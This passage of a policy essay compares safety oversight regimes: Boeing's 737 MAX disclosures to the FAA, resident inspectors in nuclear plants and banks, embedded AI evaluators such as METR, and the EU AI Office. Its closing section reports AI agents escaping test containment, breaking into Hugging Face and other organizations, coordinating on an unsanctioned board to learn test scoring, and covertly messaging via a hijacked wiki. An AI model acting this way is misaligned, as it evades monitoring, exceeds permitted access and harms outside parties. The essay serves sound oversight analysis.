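In 1976 the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it funds and NASA runs. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still put the violation on the person's record. But it waives the fine or license suspension if the person filed a report within 10 days, broke the rule unintentionally and has had no other violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents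 or a lack of competence. In the disclosure model, a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude loses almost nothing by reporting it and may avoid a license suspension.

Many airlines run a second kind of program with the FAA, in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews each employee's report and chooses a remedy, such as retraining. If the committee accepts a report, the employee generally avoids both FAA penalties and company discipline. These programs exclude intentional disregard for safety, deliberate falsification, crimes, and drug or alcohol use.

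NASA has received more than two million reports. Its staff send alerts to whoever can fix a hazard, such as a confusing chart or two waypoints with similar names. The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by about 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, when a joint team of officials and airlines was using incident reports, accident investigations and flight data to choose safety improvements. But airlines also bought better aircraft and warning systems in those years, so the effect of the reports on accidents is hard to measure.

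*Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Philosophy* (2015) applied a similar idea to violations in general, including those by companies. The Flight Safety Foundation noted that the order described the FAA's safety system as largely dependent on voluntary compliance. Under a later version, *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022), officials use training and better procedures to correct violations that arise from flawed procedures, simple mistakes, lack of understanding or diminished skills, then check that the remedy worked. They reserve legal enforcement for intentional or reckless violations, other violations that pose an unacceptable risk, and people who refuse to fix a problem, though repeated violations may also lead to it.

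The policy sounds much like the lower layers of the enforcement pyramid, but for years the FAA did not check whether it worked. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) cites a review by Congress's auditors, who found that enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification staff fell by 90 percent between 2012 and 2019. Only three of the FAA's eight offices had begun to evaluate the policy. Three others had no plans to, one of them because nobody had told it to. By 2022 the FAA had appointed an executive council to monitor the policy and report on it every year.

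### What Boeing withheld about the 737 MAX

The FAA has to certify a new airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it. It delegates part of this work to the manufacturer's employees, and expanded their authority in 2005. At Boeing these employees, called authorized representatives, act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

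Boeing was trying to compete with a new Airbus model, and it wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. But the MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

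The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four authorized representatives who knew about the test had told the FAA.

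In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, emphasizing it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. Other representatives later asked within Boeing whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS and whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the FAA did not hear about them.

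In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. FAA test pilots in another office knew, because it affected their tests, but they did not tell their colleagues. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

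Not all of this broke the rules. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the 10-second test, for example, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The FAA needed Boeing to share facts that the rules did not require it to disclose and that it had a commercial reason to withhold.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Pilots in the United States then complained about the MAX through NASA's reporting system, where the *Dallas Morning News* later found at least five such reports. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines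 Flight 302 crashed after another sensor failed, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

### What investigators found at the FAA

In its report, the House committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which the committee attributed to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, and not everyone agreed with its account of the certification process. Experts told a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer.

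Some of the evidence of capture comes from other disputes. FAA managers overruled at least 18 of the agency's officials and certified the MAX with a rudder cable that an exploding engine could damage. In 2019 FAA staff rejected Boeing's plan to remove copper foil that protected the 787's wings against lightning. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil.

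The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing's authorized representatives learned of the MCAS redesign only after the Lion Air crash. In November 2018 the FAA opened a compliance action over pressure on those representatives. According to the inspector general, Boeing asked for three extensions before it answered, and the FAA rejected the answer.

The FAA had also tried a settlement with Boeing. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company, mostly because Boeing had failed to fix known problems or prevent them from recurring. Under an agreement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million, promised to improve its procedures and faced up to $24 million more if it failed. Boeing had earned more than $80 billion in gross profit while most of the violations were occurring. By mid-2019 it had missed some of its obligations,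 but the FAA had not imposed any of the additional penalties. The FAA collected $5.4 million in February 2021.

### Boeing's deals with the Justice Department

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. The department alleged that two employees had intentionally misled the agency about MCAS, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026). On the same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises for three years. Michigan Public's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Settlement Over Deadly 737 Max Crashes* (2021) reported that Boeing admitted misleading regulators without pleading guilty.

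AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) reports that the criminal fine was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion total. Of the rest, $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. Boeing also had to build a program to prevent and detect fraud. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor because they thought the misconduct had involved few employees and no senior managers. Yet they said Boeing had frustrated the first six months of their investigation.

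On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Boeing had let the plane leave its factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The failure came two days before the agreement was due to expire, as a lawyer for the families points out in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department found in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" the promised anti-fraud program throughout its operations. This stated ground was narrower than the public's grievances over the door panel.

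Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. In December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal. Value the Markets' *Justice Department reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution* explains that he objected to diversity policies that might make race a factor in choosing the monitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the delay helped Boeing because the company could now challenge the case and prosecutors had to negotiate again. By May 2025 prosecutors had settled for a non-prosecution agreement, with no guilty plea. Daily Sabah's *US strikes deal letting Boeing avoid prosecution, DOJ says* notes that the agreement also dropped the independent monitor. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead.

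| Deal | New fine | Other main terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA settlement, 2016 | $12 million | Better procedures; up to $24 million more for failure | FAA collected $5.4 million more in 2021 |
| Deferred prosecution, 2021 | $243.6 million | $2.27 billion to airlines and families; anti-fraud program | Department found a breach in 2024 |
| Proposed guilty plea, 2024 | $243.6 million | Conviction; independent monitor; $455 million for compliance and safety | Judge rejected it |
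| Non-prosecution, 2025 | $243.6 million | $444.5 million to families; $455 million for compliance, safety and quality | In force for two years |

In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the criminal case at the department's request. Fortune reported that he said the agreement failed to secure accountability. The victims' families appealed. In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the department had not violated their rights and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can refile the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

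No individual has gone to prison over the MAX. One Mile at Time's *Boeing Avoids 737 MAX Crash Prosecution & "Felon" Label* reports that a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Civil lawsuits have continued, and *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) describes a hearing at which Boeing admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash.

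### What the penalties changed

Prosecutors calculated that Boeing had saved $243.6 million by avoiding simulator training for pilots, and they set the 2021 fine at the same amount. A fine equal to the saving is too small to deter a company that might escape detection. Compensation brought the whole settlement to about ten times the saving, but Boeing would have owed little of that compensation if the planes had not crashed.

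The crashes cost Boeing far more than the government's penalties did. By January 2020 the company had estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. The prospect of such a loss had not made its managers more careful, so they presumably did not expect a crash, and the threat of a bigger fine would probably have made little difference. An engineer with the authority to demand the test results in 2016 might have made a difference.

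The 2025 agreement at least requires Boeing to spend $455 million on safety, compliance and quality. Spread over two years, that is about a third of one percent of Boeing's 2024 revenue each year. Boeing had already offered the same sum in the rejected plea deal, and it might have spent some of it anyway after the door panel failure, so nobody can say how much spending the agreement added.

The evidence on candor is mixed. In March 2024 the head of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, told senators that Boeing had still not named the workers who might have handled the door panel. Boeing supplied the names soon afterward. The company said that reports to its internal safety channel rose by more than 500 percent in early 2024 from a year earlier. The increase is encouraging, although staff may also have had more to report. In September 2025 the FAA proposed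 fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had allegedly pressed an authorized representative to approve a plane that did not meet the standards. The House committee had described the same kind of pressure five years earlier.

### Did cooperation fail?

There is a good case that cooperation itself failed. Boeing fell short on both its 2016 settlement with the FAA and its 2021 agreement with prosecutors. After the second breach, it faced a guilty plea and a monitor but ended up with neither. Another company could reasonably conclude that it could survive breaking a promise to the government. Most of what the public knows about MCAS also emerged under pressure. The House committee sent 12 letters demanding records and collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

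However, the FAA's 2015 policy came too late to explain the decisions about MCAS in 2012 and 2013. Protected reporting had not broken down either, since pilots used it to complain about the MAX. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude has usually gained nothing from the mistake, but Boeing expected to save a great deal of money if regulators treated MCAS as a minor change. A promise of gentle treatment could not remove that incentive.

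The better explanation is that officials cooperated with Boeing but had no way to check what it told them and no credible response if it misled them. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, conceded in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off with Boeing and too focused on auditing paperwork. More inspectors alone would not have been enough. FAA test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign, and at least 18 officials objected to the rudder cable, so the agency also needed better internal communication and managers willing to back their own experts.

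Severe sanctions were hard to use because Boeing is one of only two companies that make most of the world's large airliners, and Fortune reported that a conviction could have jeopardized its status as a federal contractor. The FAA's fines were small and easy to ignore. After the door panel failure, the FAA imposed a penalty between these extremes by limiting Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX planes a month and demanding a plan to fix its quality problems. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production. Like the ban on new residents in American nursing homes, the limit gave the company a way to end the penalty. The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing safety certificates for individual MAX planes in 2019, and it returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025.

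This is one company's history, and the House committee did not examine how other manufacturers used their delegated powers. A harsher regulator might have obtained the test results from Boeing, or it might have made Boeing more careful about what it recorded in its minutes.

An AI developer's safety team is in a similar position to Boeing's authorized representatives. Its members test the company's models, depend on the company for their pay, and may be the only people who know about a worrying result. A regulator could offer them the protection that pilots have for honest mistakes, but exclude deliberate concealment. The FAA officials who let Boeing delete MCAS from the manual relied on a description that Boeing had made obsolete a few hours earlier. A regulator could also require a developer to report any significant change to a model or its safeguards after officials have reviewed them,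 and to send that report to everyone who relied on the earlier description.

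## Resident inspectors in nuclear plants and banks, and evaluators inside AI companies

The FAA learned about the 737 MAX mostly from what Boeing chose to tell it. Regulators of nuclear power and banking depend less on companies' own accounts because they station some of their staff inside the companies, where these inspectors can notice problems without waiting for anyone to report them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began a somewhat similar practice, letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, although these evaluators are employed by private organizations and have no legal powers.

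### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors to nuclear power plants in the late 1970s. The inspectors have an office at the plant, sit in on meetings, read the operators' logs and can enter the control room at any hour. Federal rules give them the same access as regular plant employees and forbid staff from warning one another that an inspector is coming. The NRC also limits how many years inspectors can spend at one site, to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect.

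In the disclosure model, a resident inspector raises the chance that officials will find a violation the company hasn't reported, so the company gains less by hiding it. But an inspector on site can miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor. Only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure water. The hole had grown for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. In 2006 the operator, FirstEnergy, agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

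### Ratings shared among chief executives

After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO by the regulation scholar Joseph Rees, takes its title from the utilities' belief that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The utilities also had a direct financial stake in one another's safety, because federal law requires every reactor owner to contribute to compensation after a major accident at any reactor.

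Every year or two, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other utilities, who run similar equipment and are hard to fool. INPO then grades the plant, keeps the grade from the public, and reveals all the grades at a closed annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives. Rees found that executives with poor grades dreaded this meeting. The criticism came from the people whose opinion probably mattered most to them, and the same people would help them improve by sending specialists and sharing what had worked elsewhere. This is close to the reintegrative shaming that Braithwaite describes.

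Financial and legal pressure reinforced the embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer required its members to belong to INPO and considered their grades when setting premiums. Rees also stresses that the NRC could step in if INPO failed to get a utility to change.

INPO had pressed the Philadelphia Electric Company for years to run its Peach Bottom plant better, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room, which the NRC's resident inspectors had not caught. The company wrote a recovery plan, but INPO concluded that senior managers had not changed their approach. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote the company a scathing letter, calling the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. Within months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired. Philadelphia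 Electric stayed in INPO, and the NRC let the plant restart in 1989 under new managers.

INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the shutdown was costing the company a lot of money and only the NRC could end it. INPO's effect on the industry as a whole is also hard to measure. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period. Rees relied heavily on interviews with people in the industry, who had reason to think well of their own institution. Still, INPO got competent outsiders into every plant and gave executives a strong reason to listen to them.

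### What savings banks did when their supervisors left

The best evidence on whether inspectors' presence matters comes from the relocation of a bank supervisor's office. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly for housing. In September 1983, the Federal Home Loan Bank that supervised these associations in five southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas, for reasons unrelated to the associations' financial health.

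*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, a 2018 draft, reports that 37 of the 48 supervision employees quit rather than go, and nearly all who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants. Two field agents divided up almost 500 associations spread over 550,000 square miles. In the later years of the savings and loan crisis, officials considered three associations per supervisor the normal maximum.

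Federally chartered associations in other districts followed the same rules but kept their supervisors, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare the two groups. The less supervised associations raised the share of their assets in risky real estate investments by about 7 percentage points. They also grew much faster and used accounting gimmicks to make their capital look larger. Commercial banks in the same region, which answered to a different supervisor, showed no such pattern, so the Texas economy is unlikely to explain the result.

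In 1986 officials sent 250 examiners and supervisors from around the country to the district for six weeks of intensive inspections, according to Bank Director. Kandrac and Schlusche found in a 2017 draft that the extra risk-taking stopped after the reinforcements arrived, but much of the damage was already done. The neglected associations were more likely to fail, and officials were slower to close the insolvent ones, which left taxpayers with larger losses.

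The study measured only the effect of having supervisors, so regulators cannot use it to decide how friendly supervisors should be. It also covers an unusual period, just after Congress had let these associations make kinds of investment they knew little about. Frontier AI developers are in a similar position, though, because they also keep gaining new ways to take risks.

Examiners checked an association's accounts for technical violations but had no authority to ask for corrections. Supervisors read the examiners' reports, visited the associations and pressed their directors to fix problems. The move drove out mostly supervisors, although the number of examinations fell too. The result therefore reflects the loss of people who could press for corrections as well as people who could find violations.

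Other research suggests that close supervision need not be a burden. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares banks that received extra attention from supervisors with similar banks that did not. The closely watched banks held safer loans and had steadier results, and their growth and profits were no lower.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Examiners can also work on site and achieve little. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervisory staff had offices inside the major banks. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong, as Beim (2014) told the Senate.

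According to a ProPublica investigation reprinted by ThinkAdvisor (2014), Beim's team could ask anyone any question and wrote frankly because the report was supposed to stay secret. The team found that managers made decisions by consensus and put findings through so many layers of review that little criticism survived. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting a superior. The report, quoted in CU Times (2014), says examiners found it demoralizing when a bank complained about them and their own managers failed to back them. Managers at the FAA similarly overruled the officials who objected to Boeing's rudder cable.

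One supervisor told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The Fed asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused. Rotating inspectors every few years would come much too late to help. Beim still wanted examiners to stay in the banks. He wanted them to monitor the banks continuously instead of relying on a single year-end examination, and to spend more time understanding how the banks made money.

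Beim's evidence comes from interviews at one institution after a disaster, when people tend to remember warnings more clearly. But the problem persisted after his report. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough to get them fixed.

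Bank examiners keep their findings confidential, partly because a bad grade could start a run on a bank. Confidentiality also helps bankers be frank with examiners, but it prevented anyone outside the New York Fed from seeing how deferential the New York Fed had become to the banks it supervised.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, now had "employee-like access" to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides what falls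 into them. The company has compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners.

The first results came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

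Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to report the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

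Even so, METR's access exposed a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement sounded more certain and more reassuring than the private one, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

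In May, before it had this access, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found the evidence inadequate, although it accepted the conclusion on other grounds. It noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the public report. The error was small, but it is the kind that people outside a company would never find.

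These reviews are good evidence that evaluators inside a company can produce more honest disclosure, at least when the company has invited them. We cannot yet tell from them whether METR's presence has led Anthropic to spend more on safety.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced narrower agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. The other two organizations are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

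| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what fits the agreed categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI may request it for non-public information |
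| Further limits on publishing | No veto over findings | Restrictions on using what employees say | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| May disclose these limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of the requests OpenAI declined. It will also give a complete, unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

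The ban on publishing results about internal models removes much of the benefit of working inside the company. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders who test only finished models would miss dangers that arise during development. Its example was a July 2026 incident, later investigated by METR, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Under its terms, Transluce could report a similar danger in an unreleased model to the board committee but not to the public.

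Apollo Research accepted a different restriction. Apollo says it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). In the coal mines that Braithwaite watched, a safety director could take the inspector aside and point to the right files. An OpenAI researcher can still do this, and Apollo can then look for proof. But if the only evidence is what the researcher said, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it, and Apollo could then tell readers only that OpenAI had declined.

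Goodfire's role is further from an inspector's. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He is happier about the other agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but he says they do not meet Altman's pledge. Many safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

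METR's assignment at OpenAI may be the most revealing. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns by trial and error) and can set its own priorities within that run. None of the four had published findings from these pilots by early December 2026, when Transluce was only starting work.

### Evaluators who can be asked to leave

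An NRC inspector can stay at a plant even if its managers want the inspector gone, while METR needs Anthropic's consent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but those terms also depend on the company's consent. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce expire automatically. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. An evaluator that hopes to return has some reason to avoid annoying its host in the first report.

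METR has been open about this pressure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the process, which included an option for silent exit. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Capture usually begins with such ties, though METR's reports so far do not read like the work of a captured organization.

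If a company ignores a finding, the evaluators can publish their disagreement or leave, but they cannot order the company to fix the problem. They resemble the savings and loan examiners, who had to hope that a supervisor would read their reports and act. INPO also had no legal power over its members, but its grades affected their insurance premiums, and a utility that ignored it could expect trouble from the NRC. AI evaluators have no comparable backing unless a government decides to use their findings.

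INPO's members could also share information more easily than AI developers can. Most utilities sold electricity in their own territories and had little to lose by teaching another company how to run a reactor. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors. A grade reveals much less than the evidence behind it, so evaluators could perhaps show the heads of all the leading developers each company's grade, as INPO does. They would first need to agree on how to grade. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She therefore worries about relying on evaluators' private judgment and wants companies to publish the evidence.

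Evaluators may also hear more because they cannot punish anyone. Pilots send their reports to NASA rather than the FAA because NASA cannot fine them, and an AI researcher may likewise talk more freely to METR than to a government investigator. This advantage would shrink if a regulator automatically received everything evaluators heard. By December 15, 2026, Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A law could give evaluators the right to stay in the company and to send a regulator their unredacted findings, while protecting the names of employees who spoke to them.

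## The EU AI Office and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR can work inside Anthropic only while Anthropic agrees. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of the most capable models, can demand documents from these companies and test their models without their consent. It has had these powers since August 2, 2026, and the Commission can fine the companies. By that date, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' computers, so the office had to choose an enforcement style almost at once.

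### A cooperative first year

The EU AI Act's duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. In the meantime, the office could approach companies only informally. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office worked with them on guidelines and a Code of Practice. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, recalls the supervision as "very cooperative".

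According to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*, OpenAI was the first to offer the Commission direct access to its newest model. Anthropic had met EU officials several times, in talks the Commission called constructive, but had not made a similar offer.

Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies whose models may pose "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or AI acting outside human control, must also assess and reduce those risks, secure their models, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

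The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. The Commission promised signatories "increased trust" and told other companies to expect more information requests. This resembles the base of the enforcement pyramid. But signing takes little effort, so by itself it is weak evidence that a company deserves more trust.

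The Code gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies some reassurance when deciding whether to report, but much less than the waiver the FAA offers pilots.

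### The powers that began in August 2026

Christoph describes three powers that the AI Office can use in sequence. It can first require a company to hand over information. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. If it finds a violation or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to fix the problem and, in the most extreme case, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

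The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3 percent maximum for companies that fail to answer an information request or refuse access to a model, although Christoph gives the maximum for these offenses as 1 percent.

This is a fairly complete enforcement pyramid. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office has said it prefers to start at the bottom, with "technical compliance dialogues". The dialogues continue alongside the new powers, and the office may turn to formal measures if they do not resolve its concerns.

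The Act also gives a company a way to settle. During a formal dialogue, the company can offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that no further action is needed. This is close to reintegrative enforcement, except that the Commission doesn't have to find that the company did anything wrong. Parker distrusted such settlements because they let a firm avoid responsibility. Boeing's broken promises are another reason for caution, since a binding commitment helps only if somebody checks that the company keeps it.

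The AI Office may struggle to do that checking. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The nonprofit Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. But the office gets help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and employees of AI companies can report violations to it through a confidential channel.

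### What happened, and who found out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), a machine-written summary on an OECD website, dates the attack to July 11 to 13 and reports that OpenAI did not notice it for days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and reported it first. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

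The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade body for smaller technology firms, complained that almost everything known about the attack came from the company that caused it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) partly remedied this. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

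By the end of July, Anthropic had disclosed its own incident, in which one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. On July 31 a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

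Two earlier incidents at OpenAI became public differently. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two outside researchers discovered this by searching the open web, and counts 15,000 edits. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* counts roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5, but according to Reuters its leadership had known for weeks.

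The following Friday, independent security researchers reported that, in another incident from May, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation about the flaw.

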